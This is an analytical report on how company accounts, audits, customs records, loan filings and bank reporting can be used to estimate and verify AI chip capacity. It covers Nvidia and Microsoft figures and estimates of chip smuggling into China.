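Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* divide data-centre revenue between the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, and everyone else. Everyone else's share rose from 32% in the quarter ending in January 2026 to 45% two quarters later. If that continues, hyperscalers' accounts will cover a shrinking share of the chips. The boundary between the two groups can change, though. During the latest of these quarters, Nvidia reclassified one company as a hyperscaler and revised the earlier figures to match.

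Company accounts also show production plans. In a single quarter, Nvidia increased its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity. At that quarter's margin, each dollar of production cost brought in about four dollars of revenue, so these commitments could support more than $1 trillion of future sales. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them, so they are better evidence of what it expects to sell than of what customers will install.

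### From dollars to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. An analyst who knows what a company spent on computing equipment can therefore estimate the power it needs:

IT power = spending on equipment / $26 billion per gigawatt

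Equipment worth $10 billion would need about 385 megawatts. The number of H100e it provides depends on the type of chip, and the estimates for three of the sites discussed earlier show how much that number varies.

| If the chips are like those at | H100e per MW | H100e from $10 billion of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 476 | About 183,000 |
| Google Omaha | 840 | About 323,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,237 | About 476,000 |

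The estimate ranges from roughly 180,000 to 320,000 H100e for chips of the kinds at Horinger and Omaha, and Abilene's newer Nvidia chips raise the upper end by almost half. The Horinger row is the least certain. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for all hardware because it finds that AI chips' cost per watt has hardly changed over time, but Huawei's prices may not follow that pattern.

Cost estimates also depend on the unit of power. When Epoch AI launched its database, it put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. The newer figures are 14% lower, but nearly all of that difference comes from a change of unit, because they include the IT overhead that server power leaves out. Dividing $44 billion by that overhead, 1.14, gives $38.6 billion.

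Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fit less well with a constant cost. According to an automated earnings-call summary on VectorShift, he said that Nvidia's products accounted for about $20 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt with its Hopper chips and $30 billion with Grace Blackwell, and would account for more with Rubin. At $30 billion, $10 billion would buy about 333 megawatts of equipment instead of 385. Huang may have been using a different definition of a gigawatt, and part of the increase could come from Nvidia selling components that other firms used to supply.

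Stargate Abilene offers only a weak check on the model. Its 824 megawatts of IT power would cost $31.3 billion at the current rate, close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $32 billion. But both figures come from Epoch AI's own cost modelling, so their agreement shows only that the modelling is consistent. Invoices for a site with a known number of chips would be a real test. Epoch AI's more detailed model assumes that an American hyperscaler owns and operates the site and fills it with a single type of Nvidia server. Epoch AI warns that real costs vary with the servers, design, location, financing and power supply.

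Microsoft's accounts can be converted to gigawatts in three ways. Dividing the year's capex by $38 billion per gigawatt gives 3.1 gigawatts. Dividing the $83.0 billion increase in servers by $26 billion gives 3.2, and dividing the $44.8 billion increase in buildings by $12 billion gives 3.7. These results are closer than we should expect, because the three figures cover different things. Capex omits leased buildings, while the buildings figure includes some of them, along with offices. The servers figure includes ordinary cloud equipment and software. All three estimates of new AI capacity would be too high if Microsoft spent a large part of the money on anything else.

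At a cost of $26 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's data-centre revenue implies that customers received equipment for 3.0 to 3.4 gigawatts in one quarter. This estimate is more useful because nearly all of that revenue comes from the kind of equipment the model describes. It still excludes chips from Google, Amazon, Huawei and others.

A rough conversion from money to capacity may be enough to expose an exaggerated claim. At $12 billion per gigawatt for land and buildings, the $746 million that Fermi America raised for its Texas campus would pay for a 62-megawatt data centre, with nothing left for computers. Fermi's plan for a far larger campus could still have succeeded if the company had borrowed more or found a tenant to pay, but the plan depended heavily on money Fermi did not yet have.

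### Paying before the computers exist

A company can pay out money long before a server is running. At the end of June, other firms owed Microsoft $27.8 billion in connection with arrangements that help it obtain server components, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had also set aside $11.3 billion in restricted investments under an agreement with a supplier. Microsoft records both sums separately from property and equipment, the category that includes its servers. An analyst who counted them as capacity might include machines that have not been built.

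Epoch AI assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold, which covers only the last part of this delay. The assumption also leaves out cases where a data hall opens late and finished servers sit in storage. With borrowing, payments can instead come after the data centre starts working, since the owner may repay its cost over many years.

Companies' fiscal years also start at different times. Nvidia's second quarter of fiscal year 2027 ended in July 2026, the same month Microsoft's fiscal year 2027 began. Anyone matching Microsoft's purchases with Nvidia's sales has to convert both to calendar dates first.

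### When an accounting choice changes capex

A company that rents a data centre may report it as a finance lease or an operating lease. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase, so Microsoft includes the building in its property and in the broader capex figure it gives investors. It excludes operating leases from that figure. Under American rules, one way a lease qualifies as a finance lease is by covering the major part of the building's remaining useful life, which many companies take to mean at least 75%.

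In July 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, announced that the company would assume a useful life of 25 years for its data centres and offices instead of 15. A 15-year lease that once covered a new building's whole useful life would now cover only 60% of it, and could become an operating lease. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* quotes Hood as saying that more of Microsoft's future data-centre leases would be operating leases as a result. Microsoft therefore lowered its expected capex for 2026 to about $175 billion, from $190 billion according to CFO Dive, although its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

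Reclassifying leases took $15 billion out of Microsoft's capex for 2026. At $12 billion per gigawatt, that reduction would look like the cancellation of 1.25 gigawatts of buildings, though nothing had been cancelled. An analyst comparing the 2026 figure with earlier years would first have to add the reclassified leases back.

### A campus in Ohio

Large sites may also depend on several companies, each of which reports only its own part. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee some of an OpenAI affiliate's lease payments at the PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. The developer, SB Energy, will build data centres there in nine phases, with about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power in total. If the affiliate defaults, Nvidia may have to cover defined parts of the rent and power bills, up to $105 billion. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's AI equipment exclusively, with limited exceptions.

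Each guarantee takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet only when the lease begins, so one of the world's largest planned data-centre campuses could be missing from OpenAI's balance sheet for more than a year. Nvidia discloses the $105 billion in the notes to its accounts but does not record it as a debt on its balance sheet, because it would owe the money only after a default.

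Those notes give the campus's location, power, tenant, chip supplier and rough schedule, which is more than capital spending figures usually show about any site. But the $105 billion guarantee is a poor basis for estimating capacity from construction cost. Dividing it by $38 billion per gigawatt gives 2.8 gigawatts, a third less than the stated 4.25, because the guarantee covers part of 20 years of rent and electricity and has no fixed relation to the cost of building the site.

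The same problem affects the $329.1 billion of leases that Microsoft had signed but not begun. If the rent only had to cover the cost of the buildings, at $12 billion per gigawatt, the leases would represent 27 gigawatts, more than the total facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. If it also had to cover the computers, bringing the cost to $38 billion per gigawatt, they would represent 8.7 gigawatts. Both calculations ignore interest and the landlord's profit, which would lower the figures. Without seeing the contracts, an outsider can tell that Microsoft plans to rent much more space, but not how many chips that space will hold.

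### Missing owners and double counting

A company's property figures can also leave out data centres held through joint ventures. An investor that doesn't control a venture generally reports its stake as a single amount, while the venture's buildings and servers stay in the venture's own accounts. Microsoft accounts for its stake of about 25% in OpenAI this way, so its $215.9 billion property figure would exclude any servers that OpenAI owned.

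Adding different companies' figures together can overstate computing capacity. Smaller cloud companies buy Nvidia's equipment under agreements worth $36 billion, in which Nvidia promises to rent capacity from them if they do not find better-paying customers. The same chips could then appear as Nvidia's revenue, the cloud company's capex, Nvidia's rental commitment and eventually an AI developer's computing costs. An analyst who added all four would count the chips four times. Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expects to pass to other companies, so the company that reports a lease may never use the building.

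These problems arise with companies that publish accounts. A private firm, a military laboratory or a state-owned data centre may publish nothing, so its purchases appear only as part of a supplier's total sales. If the supplier is also private or state-owned, outsiders may not see even that total.

### The accounts of AI developers

Private American companies generally do not have to publish accounts, but they must publish audited ones in a document called a prospectus before they sell shares to the public. An AI developer's prospectus is most useful for its disclosures about computing contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so their property figures alone would understate the capacity they can use.

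Suppliers' accounts can partly substitute for an AI company's own. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, so it has to report their dealings as related-party transactions. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that month. The revenue figure includes a share of OpenAI's sales, so OpenAI paid less than that for computing. The figure excludes any computing OpenAI bought or rented elsewhere.

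If both companies' accounts were available for the same dates, an analyst could check whether each recorded the same debt. Agreement would be good evidence of the payments. To estimate capacity from the payments, the analyst would also need the contract price of computing, which could differ greatly from what other customers pay.

### What a financial audit tests

An auditor is an independent accountant who checks whether a company's accounts are fair. Auditors mainly test four properties, which they call assertions. These properties also matter when checking computing capacity, but the questions about them are different.

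| Assertion | What a financial auditor asks about servers | What a check on computing would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Are the servers in the accounts real? | Is each listed chip at its stated site? |
| Completeness | Do the accounts include all the servers and debts they should? | Does the list include every chip the company owns, rents or controls? |
| Ownership | Does the company own or lease the servers? | Who can run work on them? |
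| Valuation | Is their value in dollars right? | Is their capacity in H100e right? |

An auditor can check that recorded machines exist by choosing entries from the company's asset register and looking for the machines, or for their invoices and delivery notes. The auditor can check that the records are complete by starting from deliveries and payments and confirming that each one was recorded in the accounts. Contracts show who owns the machines, and purchase prices and depreciation rules support their recorded value.

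Microsoft's auditor, Deloitte, concluded that the 2026 accounts were fair "in all material respects". Deloitte says it examined evidence "on a test basis", meaning that it took samples, and sought reasonable assurance of finding serious errors or fraud. It discussed two especially difficult matters, the timing of revenue from software contracts and some uncertain tax positions. Deloitte would have had to consider the servers too, but its opinion covers the accounts as a whole and does not certify how many chips Microsoft owns, what type they are or where it keeps them. The accounts could give the right value for servers even if an internal list put half of them at the wrong site.

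Financial auditors tend to look hard for servers that do not exist, because a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to claim assets it does not have. Under a limit on computing, a company would instead be tempted to leave out real servers. Audits test for omissions too, but the company could put the extra chips in a separate firm that it did not have to include in its accounts, and the auditor could approve those accounts without having missed anything.

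### How much computing an acceptable error could hide

Auditors look for errors large enough to affect a reasonable investor's decisions. They set this minimum size, called the materiality threshold, but American audit reports do not have to state it. Suppose Microsoft's threshold were $5 billion, or 3% of the $165.9 billion it earned before tax in 2026. At $26 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 190 megawatts of computing equipment.

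With chips like those at Abilene, 190 megawatts could power about 240,000 H100e, more than twice the capacity that trained Grok 4. Even with chips like those at Horinger, it could power about 90,000. An error in Microsoft's accounts that is too small to matter to shareholders could therefore leave out enough computing capacity to violate an agreement on AI.

The $5 billion figure is an assumption. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which here would be $8.3 billion and correspond to about 320 megawatts. They then use a lower threshold for individual parts of the accounts, and a smaller error can still be material if someone made it deliberately. Materiality limits how large an error an auditor may overlook when giving a clean opinion. The actual error could be far smaller or zero, and the calculation does not suggest that Microsoft has hidden any servers.

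### What a compute audit would have to add

An audit designed to check computing capacity would have to count chips. If a rule covered any group of 10,000 H100e, it would apply to equipment costing about $210 million with chips like Abilene's, or about $550 million with chips like Horinger's. The auditor would need to notice amounts 9 to 24 times smaller than the assumed $5 billion threshold, at each site as well as in the company's total.

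The company would have to provide a register that lists each chip's serial number, type, location, owner and operator, and records every purchase, move, sale and disposal. The register would also have to cover rented chips and those in joint ventures, so that the company could not remove chips from it by changing the terms of a lease. All sites would need to report on the same date, or the company could move chips from one site to another between visits.

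Sampling could make the physical check manageable. If 1% of the entries in a large register were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The same sample size works however many chips the register contains, provided that the auditor chooses the sample and the company cannot prepare for it.

An auditor who samples chips from a company's register cannot find chips the company never listed. If a company registered 100,000 chips and hid another 20,000, every chip in the sample would be in its recorded location. To test whether the register is complete, the auditor would need lists the company did not write, such as the serial numbers of chips that chip and server makers had shipped to it, and would have to trace each serial number to the register or to a proven sale or disposal. Electricity bills could show whether a site drew more power than its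 listed chips could use. Chips that arrived through an unrecorded intermediary would still be missing from the shipping lists, so the auditor would have to look for them in the records of the companies that traded and transported them.

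## Can customs, procurement and payment records trace the chips?

A server that reaches its buyer through an intermediary can leave records with customs offices at each border, the banks that handle the payments and the lender that finances the purchase. A smuggler can falsify some of these records but rarely controls all of them, so investigators look for discrepancies between records of the same transaction.

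Most of the evidence comes from American export controls. The US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some Chinese buyers have obtained them. Those buyers and their suppliers have a reason to hide the trade, so tracing their chips is a harder test of the records than tracing chips bought by companies that want investors to know how much they are building.

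### Two countries' records of the same trade

Official statistics should record a server twice when it crosses a border, as an export from one country and an import to the other. Analysts call these paired records mirror trade statistics and compare them to find gaps:

gap = imports that the buyer's country recorded − exports that the seller's country recorded

Epoch AI's research page *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for servers sent from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion, or 84% of the Chinese figure. Epoch AI published the finding in September 2026 and says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China.

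Smuggling would explain why the Chinese figure is higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling these chips is legal within China, so a Chinese importer can often declare servers accurately. An exporter in Malaysia has more reason to conceal the shipment, because American law forbids sending the chips on to China without a licence and Malaysia has required its own permit since July 2025.

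Malaysian customs officers have caught exporters mislabelling servers. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officers found 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, in a free trade zone at the country's main airport in October. The paperwork listed them as electric components. If the servers had reached China and the importer had declared them correctly, only China's trade records would have shown them as servers.

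Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials have linked the same network to seizures worth over $25 million in at least five cases. That is less than 1% of the gap, and at least two of the seizures came after the period the gap covers.

Mirror statistics miss shipments that are falsely described to customs in both the exporting and importing countries. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that in May 2025 a firm with restricted Nvidia servers at a Shanghai data centre received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis". If the shipment contained AI servers and both customs offices accepted that description, neither country's server statistics would include it.

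### Innocent reasons for a gap

Countries usually list an import under the country that made the goods, and an export under the last destination the exporter knows of. If a Chinese company bought ordinary Malaysian-made servers from a dealer in Hong Kong, Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, while China would record an import from Malaysia. The two countries' trade records would not match, even though nobody had broken a law.

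Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023. At the end of 2024, the American server maker Super Micro began shipping from a new plant there that can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. An analyst could check whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to fill the gap. Even if they are, that would not prove the trade was lawful, because smugglers also use Hong Kong.

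Differences in valuation are easier to rule out as the whole explanation. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually don't. If that added 10%, it would account for less than $0.1 billion here. A dealer's markup could matter more. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If China recorded a doubled price and Malaysia the original one, China's $3.8 billion would correspond to $1.9 billion of exports, and $1.3 billion of that would still be missing from Malaysia's records.

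The two countries might also have used different product codes. Tom's Hardware explains that heading 8471 covers laptops as well as AI servers, and that Nvidia files its servers under 8471.50 and its separate accelerators under 8473.30. If a Malaysian exporter filed a server under 8473.30 and the Chinese importer filed it under 8471.50, it would appear as a server only in China's records. Adding together each country's totals for the two codes would correct for this, but it would miss a server whose exporter had chosen an unrelated code.

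Unit prices could also help to show what was traded. The servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each, and 72 that it seized in June were worth about $180,000 each. An ordinary server costs far less. If China's customs data include the number of servers as well as their value, an analyst could calculate the average price. A low average would make the Johor factories the more likely explanation for the $3.8 billion, and a high one would point to AI hardware.

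A rise in trade is weaker evidence than a gap, because it may only mean that production has moved. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia and Singapore rose sharply in 2025 and overtook its imports from the United States, though American companies remained a vital source of the tools. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, but Malaysia was also building many data centres of its own.

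Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American smuggling case held about 141,000 H100e. At that rate, if the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, they would hold about 180,000 H100e, or 90,000 to 120,000 if the Chinese figure includes a dealer's markup. The gap is large enough to justify asking Malaysia and China for shipping records, but it is a poor measure of smuggling until someone has ruled out servers made in Johor and sold through third countries.

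### Where the world's AI chips went

In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, since chips that stay in the country where they were made never appear as imports. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

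These shares describe where the chips are, but their users may be elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that Chinese companies get roughly a fifth of their computing from data centres abroad. If China's 10% covers only the other four-fifths, its share by use would be about 12.5%.

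An earlier count by the same newsletter, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, gives a similar share for chips inside China. It adds up about 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips. That makes about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of its world total of 20 million. But the world total and many of the Nvidia and Huawei figures come from Epoch AI, so the two results would probably be close even if Epoch AI's chip data were wrong.

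Customs data tend to place a smuggled chip in its last correctly declared destination. If Taiwan reports a server sent to Malaysia and a smuggler then ships it out declared as electric components, the official records still show it in Malaysia. Anyone using these records to measure China's share has to add a separate estimate of smuggling.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing capacity in China. The estimate comes from two models of the smuggled total, one starting with chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other with chips on sale in China. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and counts how often each total results.

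The first model begins with cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips went to China or disappeared. The chips in these cases total about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for 89% of that total.

Half of the total comes from a US indictment of three people connected to Super Micro. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that the Department of Justice unsealed the indictment, which does not name the company, on 19 March 2026. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a buyer that could not have stored or used so many, and that most of them continued to China through brokers. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, over two months in 2025.

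The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Journalists found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued servers with the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia didn't look. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

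The model then allows for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share that is accurate and reached China / share of smuggling that comes to light

A rough calculation shows that the estimate depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Taking the middle of the ranges for the two big cases leaves about 190,000 H100e, and applying Epoch AI's 80% figure for the accuracy of reports lowers that to about 150,000. The true total is then about 610,000 if a quarter of smuggling is detected, 1.5 million if a tenth is, and 190,000 if four-fifths is. The full model gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly the whole range.

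Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI based its median of 25% partly on its estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. Using 60% as the upper limit in the rough sum above would raise the lowest total from 190,000 to about 255,000.

The second model uses reports by journalists who posed questions to chip dealers in China:

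smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips per dealer / share of smuggled chips that dealers handle

For 2024, the model uses ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips sold per dealer. Dealers probably handle about 82% of the trade. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 in total, and adding buyers who arrange their own imports would bring the figure to about 146,000. For the months in 2025 when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, some dealers in the model can sell far more. One seller reportedly had almost $400 million in chip sales in that period. The model's median estimate is about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

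Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the first. This produces a lower limit of 290,000, which is higher than that of either model. Averaging narrows the range when errors in one model tend to offset errors in the other. If one model is simply wrong, there is less reason to expect its errors to be offset, and a range closer to 180,000 to 2.3 million would better reflect the uncertainty.

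### How independent are the estimates?

Other researchers have made similar estimates. The table uses the conversions to H100e in Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
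| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI intervals overlap, but the two estimates share sources. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper that argues for stronger enforcement, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. ChinaTalk used that number directly for 2024, and Epoch AI used the paper's method and ranges in its model of dealers. Both also used the same Financial Times report of over $1 billion of smuggled chips in 2025 and the same Super Micro indictment.

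A single new case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the indictment. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates still differ, largely because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumed.

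As a check, a second ChinaTalk author separately estimated how much computing China would need to train its AI models and serve their users. Both authors arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e, including computing rented abroad. Their agreement is better evidence about China's total than about smuggling, since an error in the smuggled part could cancel one in the rented part. The rented part was also the least certain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

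### Tenders, company disclosures and equipment orders

Public bodies often have to publish what they want to buy and who won the contract. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million (C4ADS, 2026). The sellers were companies without credentials for the trade. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars, so a search for AI chips in contract titles alone could have missed them.

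C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips named in the documents, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The shipments are worth less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap, so records that openly name the chips can prove that a route exists but are a poor measure of its size.

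Loan documents led to a more powerful system. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries a Bloomberg investigation from November 2026 into a data centre in Shanghai. Alice Huang, who has ties to companies that invested in the site, founded Megaspeed. The investigation and its aftermath followed one rack from the lender back to its first buyer:

1. A firm called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan and offered a server rack as security. The bank's filing gave the serial number.
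2. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database. It belonged to a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte.
3. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Three days after the report, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), it said it had sent the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample.
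4. Gigabyte said it had the export permits it needed and an agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. It asked the customer to explain.

The lender needed an exact description of the rack so it could claim the equipment if the borrower didn't repay. The description gave outsiders a serial number, which satellite images and customs totals don't contain. Two firms with equipment at the same site had disclosed other restricted servers in their loan documents, though one gave no serial numbers for its 32 servers.

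These filings cover only equipment that someone pledged against a loan. Local media have described the site as designed for up to 800,000 servers, and one rack is almost no evidence of how many of those exist. The filings also did not establish who moved the rack from Malaysia to China. IBTimes UK reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted equipment to the site.

Company disclosures can also identify a customer indirectly. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants, earns 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company "with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. For chips made in China, ChinaTalk took sales figures from company reports, such as the 53,000 units that the chip maker Iluvatar had shipped by June 2025. It expects more detail from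 firms that plan to go public.

Orders for other equipment could give earlier warning than orders for chips. Manufacturers need time to build a large transformer, and its rated capacity limits how much grid power a site can draw through it. Orders for chillers indicate how much heat the owner expects to remove. Orders for networking equipment are the most closely related to the number of chips, because a large training run needs fast links between thousands of them. An analyst could use an order for high-speed switches to work out how many chips they could connect.

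Orders for transformers and chillers don't by themselves identify an AI data centre, because a factory may buy the same transformers and an ordinary cloud data centre may buy the same chillers. Owners also tend to order through contractors, whose suppliers seldom publish the name of the site. These orders are most useful once an analyst suspects a particular location or buyer and can check whether the combination of equipment makes sense.

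### How a suspicious payment becomes a lead

Banks look for financial crime in a way that governments could adapt to AI hardware. In the United States the process runs roughly as follows:

1. When a company opens an account, the bank checks its identity, its owners and the kind of business it expects to do.
2. Software compares the company's payments with that business and alerts the bank's staff to anything unusual.
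3. An investigator looks at the alert, asks for documents if necessary and decides whether there is an innocent explanation.
4. If there isn't, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It generally has 30 days from detecting the facts, and it may not tell the customer.
5. FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, compares the report with others and passes leads to investigators. They can demand records, stop shipments or bring charges.

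A suspicious activity report does not prove a crime. The bank that files it knows who paid whom, and perhaps what was on the invoice, but rarely sees the goods. Buyers and sellers settle most international trade directly by bank transfer, so the bank doesn't receive the shipping documents it would check if it were guaranteeing the payment.

In a joint notice in November 2023, FinCEN and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave banks a list of warning signs of export-control evasion, such as a customer who won't identify the final user, a price far above the market rate, and a last-minute change that routes a payment through a different country. The agencies also asked banks to put a common key term in their reports so that analysts can find the reports.

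BIS added guidance specific to AI chips in May 2025. One warning sign it lists is a buyer that cannot show its data centre has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. The alleged front company in the Super Micro case closely fits this description. A bank on its own would have trouble applying this test, but it could notice a recently formed company paying hundreds of millions of dollars for servers while spending almost nothing on rent or electricity.

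Some evidence suggests that bank reports of suspected export-control evasion produce leads. In 2023, FinCEN analysed 333 reports about suspected evasion of the controls on Russia and found almost $1 billion in suspicious transactions. Those controls cover many kinds of goods. The figure also counts only what banks found suspicious, so it doesn't show how many violations the reports uncovered or stopped.

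Prosecutors have also used ordinary fraud law. Fortune (2025) reported on charges in Singapore over about $390 million of server deals in which the accused allegedly disguised the final users. A false statement to the supplier can support a fraud case even if nobody has found the servers.

Chip suppliers also check their customers, but these checks have failed to prevent suspicious sales. Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to IBTimes UK. In another case that Epoch AI counts as smuggling, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff. Suppliers earn money from sales, so their checks are weaker evidence than checks by someone with no financial stake in the sale.

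A rule Commerce issued in November 2026 would create better records. According to ChinaTalk, exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to computing equal to more than about 760 H100s. A data centre that does not answer questions about its customers may count as a violator. Advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

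The reports and licences would supply some of the information missing from Malaysia's records. The Straits Times notes that Malaysia requires a permit for American AI chips to leave the country but no licence for them to enter, so officials have no list of arrivals to compare with departures. They have asked Nvidia for the names of its Malaysian buyers. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether Commerce will enforce the rule.

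### Would the same approach work for AI projects?

The informal proposal to adapt anti-money-laundering methods would link many public records in one network. Its author suggests, for example, getting shipment records from the commercial databases ImportGenius and Panjiva, and tender records from the European Union's Tenders Electronic Daily and the American government's contract site. Data on water use could show activity at a site.

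The author's one working example is a tool that acquaintances built to search Ukraine's public procurement site and estimate the country's computing capacity. He proposes starting with a small version and expects a full one to need many people and a lot of money.

The proposal relies entirely on public information, so it leaves out the strongest part of the system it imitates. Banks must by law identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and investigators can demand more documents. An analyst with only public records can notice that three new companies share an address, but cannot find out whether the same person is paying for all their servers. A government could make that check possible, but only by giving analysts access to private financial data.

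False alarms would be a problem even with a good method. Suppose 100,000 companies buy data-centre equipment and 100 of them are secretly supplying a forbidden project. A system that flags 90% of those 100 and 2% of the others would flag 90 guilty companies and 1,998 innocent ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be false.

Ordinary bank monitoring has a similar difficulty. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up about 4% of the reports. Banks have an interest in making the rules look wasteful, and a report without a visible follow-up may still help an investigation later. Even so, the figures suggest that a new category of reports would need to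 be defined narrowly, for example as large purchases of restricted chips by companies with no data centre.

Intermediaries weaken payment records as much as customs records. A buyer can split an order among several companies, and each payment may look ordinary to the bank that handles it. If a Chinese company pays a Malaysian one in yuan through Chinese banks, the payment need not involve an American bank. Financial intelligence units can exchange information across borders, but only if their governments choose to. Cooperation can be limited even between governments that are supposed to be partners. According to The Straits Times, Singapore said in November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

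Chips that a country makes for itself are the hardest to trace through these records. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips supply about half of the computing capacity inside China. They never cross a border, and their buyers can pay through domestic banks that report only to the Chinese authorities.

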